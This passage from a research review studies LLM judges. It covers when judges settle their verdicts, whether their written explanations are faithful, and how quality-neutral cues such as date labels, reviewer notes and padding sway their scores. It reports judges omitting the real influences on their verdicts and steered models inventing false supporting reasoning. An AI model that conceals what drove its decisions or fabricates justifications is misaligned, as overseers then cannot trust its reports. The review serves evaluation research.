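A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". As a control, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to w(ℓ). The probe direction changed more answers than the random ones for every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly because random directions had less effect on these larger models. A strong enough push in any direction can make a model's answers random, which changes about half of them when there are two options.

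The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning in cases where steering had led to a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200 cases, it found:

- 47 with a false premise and a conclusion that followed
- 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow
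- 108 with a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow
- 5 with sound reasoning, which must be misclassified because the answers were wrong

Coherent invented support made up less than a quarter of the sample, and more than half of the sample was incoherent. Incoherent reasoning also became more common as the push grew stronger.

The experiment can't show that the models had settled on an answer before writing, because the researchers kept pushing while the models wrote their final answers and may have changed the answer token directly. This would easily explain the cases where the premises are true but the conclusion is unrelated. Cox and colleagues point out that stopping the push just before the answer would test this.

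They also tried the method on GPT-OSS-20B, which its developers trained to reason before answering. The AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had almost no more effect than random directions did, even on anachronisms. The results from the five instruction-tuned models may therefore not apply to judges built on reasoning models.

### A leaning that can change is not a commitment

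An early answer is a commitment only if later reasoning can't easily overturn it. The last two columns of the table give evidence on this from 50 questions per model and task that the model had originally answered correctly.

When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "...", at most 20 percent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models usually didn't need the written reasoning, but they hadn't necessarily decided before writing it. A model can also work out the answer from the question when it has to reply. This may have happened on logical deduction, where the answer was hard to predict before the model wrote its reasoning, but removing the reasoning changed only 6 percent of answers.

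For the misleading version, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronisms task, the models then changed 52 to 78 percent of their answers, although the probe had predicted their answers on this task almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it. A model probably rarely writes such reasoning itself. The early answer may usually stand because it shapes the reasoning the model writes, not because the model ignores that reasoning.

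### Predicting success is not predicting the answer

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to predict, before the first token, whether the written reasoning on a mathematics problem would end in a correct answer. On test sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were right 60 to 76.4 percent of the time.

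Much of this accuracy came from the wording of the problems. BERT, a small text classifier that saw only the prompt, was right 53.5 to 69.1 percent of the time. On the Olympiad problems that Llama attempted, for example, BERT scored 69.1 percent and the probe 76.4 percent. The activations improved accuracy over the wording alone, but by less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A model can contain information about how hard a problem is without having solved it. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama halfway through its reasoning and asked for the answer. Its reply matched its eventual answer on only 28 to 42 percent of problems, depending on the dataset. The interruption probably changed some answers, since the match was only 57 percent on Olympiad problems even after 99 percent of the reasoning. But Llama solved just 9 to 26 percent of the problems without written reasoning,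 compared with 50 percent with it. On problems like these, the model usually seems to reach its answer while writing out its reasoning.

### An unexplained figure for judges

Judging can resemble either kind of task. Noticing that an answer is in the wrong language is a bit like spotting an anachronism, while checking a long proof is closer to solving a math problem. So it would be useful to know how often judges decide before they write out their reasoning.

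In an appendix table, Mukherjee and Sitaram report a "CoT pre-commit" value of about 0.80 (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning). They describe the measure only as "frac. before", and the table doesn't identify the judges, the benchmark or the method. The value may mean that about 80 percent of verdicts were fixed before the reasoning, or only that some early reading of the verdict matched the final one about 80 percent of the time.

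Under the second interpretation, the figure could be a base rate, with the judges picking the same letter on 80 percent of pairs. The position flip rate in the same table is 0.95 to 1.0, so the judges could have a default this strong. Without the missing details, 0.80 is weak evidence that judges decide early.

A better test would apply the method of Cox and colleagues to judges. Researchers could predict the verdict from the judge's activations before it writes its explanation. They could then check whether these predictions are more accurate than always guessing the same verdict, or than predicting from the answers' length and position. They could also edit the explanation to favour the other answer and count how many verdicts change.

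### Cues that the explanation leaves out

Researchers know more about whether a judge's explanation mentions what influenced the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added a sentence dating one text in each pair to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the dates and ran the same pairs again.

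GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it had the newer date and 42 percent when it had the older one. For Gemini, the figures were 58 and 42 percent. The effect on stories was smaller, at 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Authorship labels also affected Gemini's choices between stories. It chose the first story 83 percent of the time when the first was labeled as written by a human and the second by a language model, and 61 percent of the time when the labels were swapped.

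The explanations cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned the date labels. GPT-4o's 30-point shift means that swapping the dates changed its choice on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, so its explanations for those pairs left out something that affected the choice. A single explanation that omits the date would prove little, because the date may have made no difference to that pair.

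However, the judges had to give their verdict before explaining it, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. The study shows that judges give incomplete reasons for choices they have already made, but not whether a judge that reasons first has decided before it starts writing.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. For example, a judge might prefer an answer partly for its clarity and partly for its date. If it mentions only the clarity, its explanation is incomplete but still true. Measurements of whether a model acknowledges a hint are also error-prone. When gpt-oss-20b labelled a model as having credited a hint, human annotators agreed only 36 percent of the time.

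### Reasoning by criteria and locking the evidence

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a different procedure makes judges less susceptible to such cues. Their five judges had 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments, each pair consisted of two paraphrases by the same language model, so neither summary was meant to be better. The researchers compared three procedures:

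- In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation.
- In criterion-guided reasoning, it assesses accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- In Proof-Before-Preference, it first writes notes with quotations and no verdict. It then scores the summaries from those notes, which it can't change.

When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, its share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points in the baseline, 9 to 14 with criterion-guided reasoning and at most 2 with locked notes. Giving one summary a more confident tone had almost the same effects. With criterion-guided reasoning, 48 to 70 percent of the explanations fitted the padding, for instance by praising the summary's detail, compared with 15 to 26 percent with locked notes.

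It's unclear whether these results show, as they seem to, that reasoning by criteria makes a judge easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues describe notes and scores that come before the verdict, but the prompt they print puts the verdict first and the explanation second. If they used that prompt, the judges wrote no reasoning before choosing. Only Proof-Before-Preference clearly makes the judge write its reasoning before its verdict.

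Part of the advantage of locked notes comes from ties. On unlabelled pairs, the judges called a tie 82 to 94 percent of the time with locked notes and almost never in the baseline. A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, but a judge that nearly always calls one has little room to be swayed. The procedure may help less when one summary is better. The study reports no confidence intervals.

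In another test, the judges first saw false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from an older kind of program, and then saw the true labels. They changed 75 to 85 percent of their verdicts under the baseline and criterion-guided procedures, and 5 to 22 percent with locked notes. No condition repeated the question with unchanged labels, so some of these changes may come from asking twice, but either way, the verdicts that changed so readily were not firm.

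### Listing the evidence first

The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* wrote some reasoning before the verdict, yet they often took a side when the evidence was labelled as conflicting. For example, one claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

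The author, Haoran Xu, tested whether listing the evidence would help. In one conversation, the judge listed the items that support the claim and those that refute it. In a new conversation, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. The table shows how many of about 150 conflicting claims received a one-sided verdict from each of four recent models. The last column can be calculated from the others.

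| Judge | One-sided before | One-sided after listing | Earlier ones corrected | New ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 20 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 14 | 19 |

Listing the evidence corrected 42 to 55 percent of the one-sided verdicts. But it also led to new ones, so the net reduction was 39 percent at best, and Mistral Small 4 ended up with more one-sided verdicts than before. Some changes in both directions may be random, since gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on 22 percent of claims when two providers ran it with the same prompt.

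On claims where the evidence pointed only one way, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered "conflicting" 20 percent of the time after listing, up from 9 percent. It had become more likely to call any evidence conflicting, which accounts for part of its improvement.

GPT-5.6 Terra listed evidence against its own verdict in 18 of its 27 remaining one-sided cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 23 of its 33, so many of these verdicts weren't oversights. When Xu asked these two judges in a separate conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, they answered yes for about two thirds of the claims where they had originally taken a side.

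This could mean that the judges had already settled their verdicts and no listed evidence would change them. But a judge can also disagree with the label because it weighed both sides and found one much stronger. The labels are also uncertain. Two reviewers checked 20 of the claims, and they never both marked the same claim as conflicting.

### When reasoning changes the verdict

If a judge has already decided before it writes its explanation, removing the explanation should make no difference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves first with the same judges answering directly. On easy comparisons, most judges, including many strong ones, were less consistent without an explanation. On hard comparisons, the effect depended on the judge. Without an explanation, Qwen3-30B became 52 percent worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady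 or improved slightly. The explanation therefore affected many verdicts, though more consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate.

A judge's explanation can be long and still add little. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces a judgment in which GPT-4.1 compares two answers under five headings. Under four of them (correctness, helpfulness, relevance and missing information), it repeats essentially the same criticism, that one answer ignored the user's requirements. A reader might take the repeated criticism for four separate checks.

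Comparing quick verdicts with reasoned ones is hard because the prompts often differ in other ways too. In *SLMJury* (2026), small judges decide whether a solution is correct, either in a single word or after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. The quick prompt also tells the judge to look only at the final answer, so a difference between the verdicts could come from that instruction. Models that always reason before answering use up the quick prompt's ten-token limit before they reach a verdict.

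## Does settling depth predict a judge's errors?

No published study appears to have tested whether settling depth predicts a judge's errors. Researchers have measured the depth at which verdicts form and predicted which verdicts are unreliable, but they haven't compared the two for the same judgments. The closest results show that a judge's activations often contain some information about whether its verdict is reliable, but not that settling depth is part of that information.

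### Across judges or within one judge

The claim that early verdicts are worse could mean that judges that settle early make more errors than other judges, or that a single judge makes more errors on the pairs it settles early. Either can be true without the other. If large judges settle later than small ones and are more accurate, early-settling judges will be worse on average. But each judge could still make its fewest errors on the pairs it settles earliest, if those pairs are easy. The skimming hypothesis concerns individual verdicts, so it depends mainly on how a single judge's errors vary with settling depth.

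Mukherjee and Sitaram report the closest result on differences between judges. Across 39 judges, they found no significant correlation between causal decision depth and how much a probe improved on the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.06, p = 0.73). They conclude that how early a verdict can be changed and how much human preference a probe can recover are separate properties of a judge.

This result doesn't show whether settling depth predicts a judge's error rate, because the improvement is a difference between two accuracies. If one judge is right 60 percent of the time and its probe 70 percent, and another judge is right 80 percent of the time and its probe 90 percent, both improvements are 10 points, but the first judge makes twice as many errors. Improvement and error rate are related in practice, since weak judges gained more. The probe raised the accuracy of the weakest quarter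 of judges from 50 to 65 percent and narrowed their gap with the strongest quarter from 17 to 8 points. A very strong relation between depth and error rate might therefore have produced a detectable correlation between depth and improvement, but a moderate one could easily have been missed. With 39 judges, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with true values from about −0.26 to 0.37. The rough depth measurements would also pull any real correlation towards zero.

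Mukherjee and Sitaram have an accuracy and a settling depth for each of these judges, so they could calculate the missing correlation without a new experiment. But the judges differ in size, family and training as well as in depth.

The data include only one settling depth per judge, so they can't show whether the depth at which a judge settles on a particular pair predicts an error on that pair.

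### Predicting which verdicts will flip

The closest evidence on individual judgments concerns position flips. Shaik and colleagues tested whether a judge's activations with the answers in one order could predict whether its preference would change when the order was swapped. Their judges wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then a verdict. Just before the verdict, the researchers recorded the residual stream a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers, and at the second-to-last layer. They trained linear probes on these vectors and chose among the four layers using validation data. They used the swapped run only for labels, not as input to the probes.

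The results are AUROC values (another name for AUC), so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline uses measures that don't require activations: the judge's stated confidence, its verdict margin, the difference in length between the answers, and which answer it chose.

| Judge | JudgeBench pairs flipped | Margin alone | Combined baseline | Probe | Probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
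| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

On the 534 JudgeBench pairs, the probes beat the combined baseline by 0.062 to 0.113, and the confidence interval for each difference excluded zero. The probes also worked on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons without retraining.

A probe could do well here by detecting only which answer the judge is about to choose. If a judge leans towards the first answer, its choices of the first answer are more likely to flip than its choices of the second. Shaik and colleagues therefore also compared flipped and stable pairs on which the judge had made the same choice. The probe's lead over the baseline grew to between 0.108 and 0.126, so it was detecting something other than the judge's choice.

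The probe reads the vector at one fixed point in the network, so this result doesn't measure settling depth. The study reports the selected probe's accuracy but not the depth at which it worked best.

A flip is also not the same as an error. Suppose a judge flips on 37 percent of pairs, as Qwen3-8B did, and is right on 50 percent of those pairs and 65 percent of the others. The pairs it flips on would then account for about 46 percent of its errors and 31 percent of its correct verdicts. Even knowing exactly which pairs those are would predict errors with an AUROC of only 0.57.

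### Where a judge's reliability is easiest to read

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a linear probe on a judge's activations at the last token to predict directly whether its verdict was correct. The judges reasoned in writing and expressed any doubts before giving a verdict. Middle layers worked best, and the researchers chose layer 16 of 32 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, layer 32 of 80 for a 70-billion-parameter one, and layer 8 of 24 for gpt-oss-20B.

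The probes' main strength was calibration, meaning that about 70 percent of verdicts given a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. But a well-calibrated probe can still fail to pick out errors. The small Llama judge was right on 55 percent of JudgeBench pairs, so a probe that assigned a confidence of 0.55 to every verdict would be perfectly calibrated and useless for finding mistakes. The judge's actual probe had an average calibration error of 0.119, compared with 0.188 for the judge's stated confidence, but its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect verdicts was only 0.524, barely better than chance. Across seven judges, the probes' AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. On RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors, most of the probes were too cautious and were less well calibrated than the judges' stated confidence.

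Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, used a simpler reading. For each possible verdict c, they averaged the activations just before the verdict over the judge's correct verdicts and over its wrong ones, and took the difference:

v(c) = (mean of h where the judge correctly chose c) − (mean of h where it wrongly chose c)

A new verdict scores high if its activations point in the direction v(c) for the verdict the judge has just given. Each verdict has its own direction because, if a judge is right more often when it chooses A, a single direction for all verdicts will partly detect the choice of A. In Qwen3-8B before any training as a judge, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.534 on MT-Bench, and the separate directions had 0.712. A comparison of settling depths could also partly measure which letter the judge chose if the lens favours one letter.

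When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the judges on a confidential auditing task, the most informative layer moved deeper. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, it moved from layer 12 to layer 20 (a depth of 0.36 to 0.58, since the study numbers layers from 0). In Qwen3-14B, which has 40, it moved from layer 27 to layer 38 (0.70 to 0.98). If accuracy changes little from layer to layer around the peak, small differences could produce shifts this large. Even so, researchers can't assume that a layer they chose before fine-tuning is still the best one afterwards.

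The larger judge's errors are easiest to detect at a depth of 0.98, where only one layer remains, so its verdict has almost certainly settled before then.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the VERA score's advantage over the probability the judge gave its verdict. Before fine-tuning, the VERA score had an AUROC of 0.812 on the auditing task for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.593 for the verdict probability, and the gap was similar for the larger judge. On MT-Bench, the VERA score led by 0.074 for the smaller judge and 0.034 for the larger one. After fine-tuning, the two scores never differed by more than 0.014. If settling depth contains extra information about errors, it may be useful mainly in judges that have not been fine-tuned for judging.

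### When confidence is highest on the wrong answers

The verdict margin requires no extra computation, so settling depth is worth measuring only if it improves on the margin's prediction of errors. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a risk–coverage score to test how well the margin identifies reliable verdicts. They ranked verdicts from most to least confident and measured accuracy on the most confident share as that share grew. Their reported figures are consistent with the score being the average accuracy across all shares. If so, a random ranking would score the same as the judge's overall accuracy.

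On the misleading part of LLMBar, ranking by the margin scored 0.431. Mukherjee and Sitaram call this below chance, taking chance to be 0.5. The judges' accuracy on this set, 0.456, is a fairer baseline, and the score is below that too, so the judges were slightly less accurate where they were more confident.

Ranking verdicts by a probe's confidence scored 0.822 on the same set. Most of that lead comes from the probe's more accurate verdicts, and only a little from better ranking. The table separates the two effects for all eight benchmarks by subtracting each method's accuracy from its score, assuming that the margin combines both orders of the answers.

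| Benchmark | Score, margin | Gain over judge's accuracy | Score, probe | Gain over probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading | 0.431 | −0.025 | 0.822 | +0.064 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.744 | +0.060 | 0.921 | +0.081 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.876 | +0.061 | 0.939 | +0.071 |
| MT-Bench | 0.780 | +0.083 | 0.823 | +0.084 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.677 | +0.069 | 0.697 | +0.075 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.667 | +0.051 | 0.671 | +0.048 |
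| HH-RLHF | 0.622 | +0.040 | 0.592 | +0.029 |
| JudgeBench | 0.567 | +0.022 | 0.555 | +0.015 |

On seven of the eight benchmarks, the margin ranks the judge's verdicts about as well as the probe's confidence ranks the probe's own verdicts. It fails only on the misleading pairs. A preference for longer answers would explain this failure. The margin would then be widest where one answer is much longer than the other, and in the misleading pairs the longer answer is usually worse.

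Settling depth could fail in the same way. A judge might settle early on the wrong verdict in LLMBar because one response is much longer, and early on the right verdict in RewardBench because one response is obviously better. If a study pooled the two benchmarks, these effects could cancel out and leave no correlation between depth and errors.

The failure may also depend on the judge. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general judging data, the probability it assigned to its LLMBar verdicts separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.576, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

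### Error detectors that follow the layers

Some methods try to detect errors from how a prediction changes across the layers. Settling depth summarises those changes in one number, so it would be a more promising signal if these methods did much better than final confidence.

Radharapu and colleagues included one such method, Chain-of-Embedding, in their comparison on JudgeBench. It scores how the activations change from layer to layer over the whole of the judge's written output. The better of its two versions clearly beat the model's maximum token probability in two of seven judges. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, it had an AUROC of 0.521, compared with 0.468, so neither score was much use. In gpt-oss-20B, it reached 0.691, compared with 0.435, but a score called energy, which uses only the final output, reached 0.715. In the other five judges, Chain-of-Embedding was between 0.05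 worse and 0.01 better than maximum probability. This is the only test of a layer-path score on judges among these studies, and its results are not encouraging. They don't rule out settling depth as a predictor, because it measures when the leading verdict stops changing, not how much the activations move.

Outside this literature, the task closest to judging is deciding whether a statement is true. Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, gave six Llama and Qwen models 6,084 statements and asked for a one-word reply. At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the scores of "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". They then trained a small network on these scores to predict whether the statement was true, and tested it on topics absent from its training data.

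In Llama-3.1-8B, the network was right 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for a probe on the full activations and 90.0 percent for the model's own replies. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 73.9, 75.0 and 50.8 percent. A few scores per layer therefore preserved nearly all the information the probe could use. Lee and Yoshinaga compared the network only with the model's replies and the probe, so it remains open whether the path adds any information beyond the model's final confidence.

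The paths themselves differed between right and wrong replies. The chosen word pulled far ahead of its opposite when the models were right, but when they were wrong, the gap was narrower and the rejected word's rank varied more. This may only mean that wrong replies tend to be close calls, which could also be seen from the final margin. The words for "true" also tended to rise earlier than the words for "false", whatever the statement, so a correct "False" could settle later than a careless "True" just because of the word itself.

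*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) compares a layer path with final confidence in the prediction of ordinary text. The path score predicted whether Qwen3-0.6B's next token was correct with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final probability. But the largest part of the score is the share of layers in which the correct token ranks among the top ten. Calculating this requires knowing the correct token, so the score contains part of the answer it is supposed to predict and can't detect errors when the answer is unknown. Even with this advantage, it did much worse than final probability on tokens with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 (0.601 compared with 0.837).

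Rathi also found that when the correct token rose sharply only in the last quarter of the layers, the final prediction was wrong 86 percent of the time. This would link lateness to error, the opposite of what the skimming hypothesis predicts and what the deep-thinking ratio suggests for mathematical reasoning. But Rathi's finding is about when the correct token rises, not when the model settles on the token it ends up predicting, which is what settling depth measures.

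*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) follows the path of a model's activations across the steps of a written solution. Features of the path in late steps predicted whether the final answer was correct, with an average AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for early steps. Logit-lens readings at the boundaries between steps reached at most 0.765. However, the activations at the marker before the final answer reached 0.81 alone, so the rest of the path added only about 0.02.

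None of these studies shows that settling depth predicts a judge's errors better than final confidence does. The largest gains come from comparisons with a weak baseline or from a score that uses the correct answer.

### A test with one depth per judgment

Researchers could answer this question with existing models and benchmarks. They would need the settling depth of each judgment, a label for whether the verdict was wrong, and a test of whether depth and output together predict errors better than the output alone.

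Anyone testing this would first have to check that the judge gives its verdict at the point where they measure it. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told judges to answer with exactly one character. On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 judges still began with something else on 12 to 49 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the labels. When the researchers took the higher-scoring label on these pairs, it stood for the same position in both orders of the responses 90 percent of the time, nearly always the first position. When they let the judges finish writing, the preference flipped on 48 percent.

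Accuracy on these pairs was close to guessing with either method. If such a default for the first position also settles early, including these pairs would make early verdicts look less accurate than late ones, even if the judge never skims when it answers directly. The test should therefore use only pairs on which the judge's most likely first token is a verdict. This can't be assumed, since Qwen3-8B did so on every LLMBar pair but on only 51 percent of JudgeBench pairs with the same labels.

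Each judgment then needs two depths that fail in different ways:

- The lens depth is the layer after which the leading letter no longer changes. Researchers could read it with a tuned lens and apply softmax to the answer letters alone, as *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) does for multiple-choice questions. They should also record when the letters become the leading candidates, which in the two-option fake-news detectors of *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) often happens only in the upper layers.
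- The cutoff depth is the shallowest layer after which the verdict no longer needs the answers. To find it, researchers would block attention to both answers from every later position in the text, in all layers after layer ℓ. They would repeat this for each ℓ and take the first one from which the verdict always stays the same.

Patching from the swapped run is a more familiar causal measure, but it doesn't work on pairs with a position flip, which contained 46 percent of the errors in the earlier example.

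Researchers should run every pair in both orders and measure the settling depth in each run. All runs based on the same question should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a model could recognise a test question from training.

They would then fit two models of the probability of an error:

baseline: log-odds of error = b₀ + b₁·margin + b₂·length + b₃·difficulty + b₄·letter

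full: log-odds of error = baseline + b₅·depth

Length is the chosen answer's length minus the other's, and letter is the verdict the judge gave. The result is the added AUROC:

ΔAUROC = AUROC(full) − AUROC(baseline)

Of the controls, difficulty is the hardest to measure. The share of other judges that get the pair wrong could be a poor measure, because those judges may have the same preference for length. Controlling for their errors would then remove some of the effect of skimming that the test is meant to find. For JudgeBench, a better measure would be how often language models solve the underlying question themselves.

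The benchmarks should include JudgeBench, where length hardly predicts the label; the misleading LLMBar pairs, where length predicts the wrong answer; and an ordinary preference set such as MT-Bench. Researchers should fit the models on some benchmarks and test them on the others, as Shaik and colleagues did with their probes. They should also test within each benchmark, because a baseline that learned the effect of length on MT-Bench may do badly on LLMBar, and depth could then seem useful only because the baseline did badly.

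The test would need more data than the flip study. With 534 pairs, the intervals around the probe's lead over the baseline were about ±0.03 to ±0.06. Narrowing them to ±0.02 would take roughly two to eight times as many pairs. Lens depths may also vary little, since the median in pairwise judges was 0.91. If most verdicts in a 32-layer judge settle within the same three or four layers, a real effect will be hard to detect.

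### Which results would count for or against skimming

The added AUROC shows whether settling depth helps predict errors, but not whether errors rise or fall with depth, so researchers would also need the sign of b₅. If the skimming hypothesis is right, b₅ should be negative, with more errors at shallower depths.

| Result | What it would mean for the skimming hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Early verdicts are wrong more often, by both measures and on held-out benchmarks | Supports it |
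| Late verdicts are wrong more often | Contradicts it and suggests that easy pairs settle early |
| Depth helps only when the baseline omits the margin | No separate support, since depth may just reflect how close the call was |
| Only the lens depth helps | Weak support, since the lens or the answer format may explain it |
| The gain is close to zero, with a narrow interval | Contradicts it for these judges |

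Researchers should decide in advance how small a gain counts as close to zero. An upper limit of 0.02 would be reasonable, because a smaller gain would hardly justify reading every layer.

If a judge relies on length when it settles early, its early verdicts should be right about half the time on JudgeBench pairs, where length is almost unrelated to the label, and much less than half the time on the misleading LLMBar pairs. Where length favours the better answer, early verdicts should be at least as accurate as late ones. If early verdicts were equally poor on all three kinds of pairs, a default preference for one letter would explain them better than a preference for length.

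## Does settling depth predict how easily a judge is misled?

No published study appears to have tested whether judges are easier to mislead on the verdicts they settle early. In the closest evidence, researchers could detect misleading cues in a judge's early layers but could still undo much of the cues' effect on the score in late layers. In a small experiment with code, how easily a judge was misled seemed to depend on whether it could solve the task itself.

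### What counts as misleading a judge

A judge is exploitable if changes that leave an answer's quality untouched raise its score or flip a verdict in its favour. For one kind of change, researchers can measure this as

exploitability = share of verdicts that move towards the edited answer − share that move the same way after a neutral edit

In the cube example, the change might be a note under answer B saying that earlier reviewers liked it. If the note leads the judge to choose B in 30 of 100 such pairs, and an uninformative note does so in 4, the exploitability is 26 percent.

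Researchers need to check for position bias in each pair of answers, because averaging over both orders can hide it. A judge that always outputs "A" gives each answer half of its verdicts on average, just like a judge with no preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this masking in questions about values. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with the options in one order and all 20 with the order reversed, so its average looked neutral.

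The skimming hypothesis predicts that quality-neutral changes influence the judge in its early layers, and that they have the most effect on pairs the judge settles early. The first prediction could hold without the second if a cue enters early on every pair but decides the verdict on only some.

Counting flips alone could be a misleading test of the second prediction. Suppose padding an answer moves the verdict margin by 0.5 in its favour on every pair. It will flip only the pairs where the other answer led by less than 0.5. Close calls tend to settle late under the last-change rule, so late verdicts would seem more exploitable even though the padding moved every margin by the same amount. Researchers should therefore also record how far the margin moves, and take the settling depth from the run without the edit.

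### Seven cues and what they do to scores

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. The judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10, without writing any reasoning. For each answer, the researchers made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each of seven cues. The table shows how these cues changed the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, which was 5.84 for the original answers.

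| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Note on what earlier reviewers thought | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Note on the author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations, or remarks that they are missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Slightly longer or shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Note that the answer was or wasn't revised | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Name of a strong or weak model as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
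| Scholarly or emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Only the note about careful revision raised scores much, and favourable reviews lowered them. For all seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable cues raised them. The average drop was 0.85 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1.

Computer science students compared edited answers with the originals to check that the edits left quality unchanged. Their average ratings of overall quality were between 2.94 and 2.99 for the six cues checked, where 3 means equal quality. This is good evidence for the changes in wording and tone, but weaker evidence for the added notes, because the students saw both versions and could tell that the answer was the same. The judge saw only one version, and a remark that most reviewers disliked an answer is some evidence about its quality.

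### How the cues appear across the layers

The researchers recorded the activations of three judges at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, they compared the vector for an edited answer with the vector for the original:

Δh(ℓ) = h_edited(ℓ) − h_original(ℓ)

For a given cue, these differences lay mostly along a few directions. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, five directions accounted for at least 83 percent of the variation for each of the five cues analysed.

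They also used a linear classifier and linear discriminant analysis to each find a direction that separates the activations of edited answers from those of original ones. The table gives the classifier's AUC and the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical. The last layer is layer 31.

| Layer | Classifier AUC | Similarity of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
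| 5 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

An unfavourable cue is therefore already easy to detect at layer 5, a depth of about 0.2, and easiest between layers 10 and 15. The two methods agree better in later layers. The researchers describe this as the bias direction sharpening with depth.

The early detection fits the first prediction, but it only shows that information about the cue has reached the decision position. Several of the cues are notes at the end of the answer, close to that position, so attention can bring in information about them at once. Information about a note might arrive at layer 5 but not affect the score until much later layers.

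The sharpening is also hard to interpret because it could partly reflect the lower scores themselves. The researchers estimated the directions from answers whose scores had dropped by about two points or more, so in the late layers the difference between the edited and original vectors must include the difference between, say, a 6 and a 4. However, the activations didn't group by score in a map of layer 25.

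### Pushing the score up and down

To test whether the directions affect the score, the researchers added them to the activations of original answers, one layer at a time. They measured the effect as the average distance scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Adding the direction for unfavourable reviews shifted scores by 1.33 points at layer 7 and 3.43 points at layer 31. Random directions of the same length shifted scores by an average of 0.31 points at layer 31.

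The two layers can't be compared directly, because the push at layer 31 was 15 times as large. Xu, Li and colleagues describe the bias as spread broadly across layers, with no single critical layer. The shift, averaged over three ways of estimating the direction, was between 0.4 and 0.7 points throughout the middle layers.

Subtracting the direction from the activations of edited answers worked best in late layers. For three cues, it undid 52 to 62 percent of the shift at layers 24 to 29, and 45 to 54 percent on answers not used to find the direction. The cue's effect was therefore still reversible at a depth of 0.8 or more. This seems to contradict the first prediction but doesn't necessarily, because even a score that had settled at layer 10 is still present in the vector at layer 25, where an edit could change it directly.

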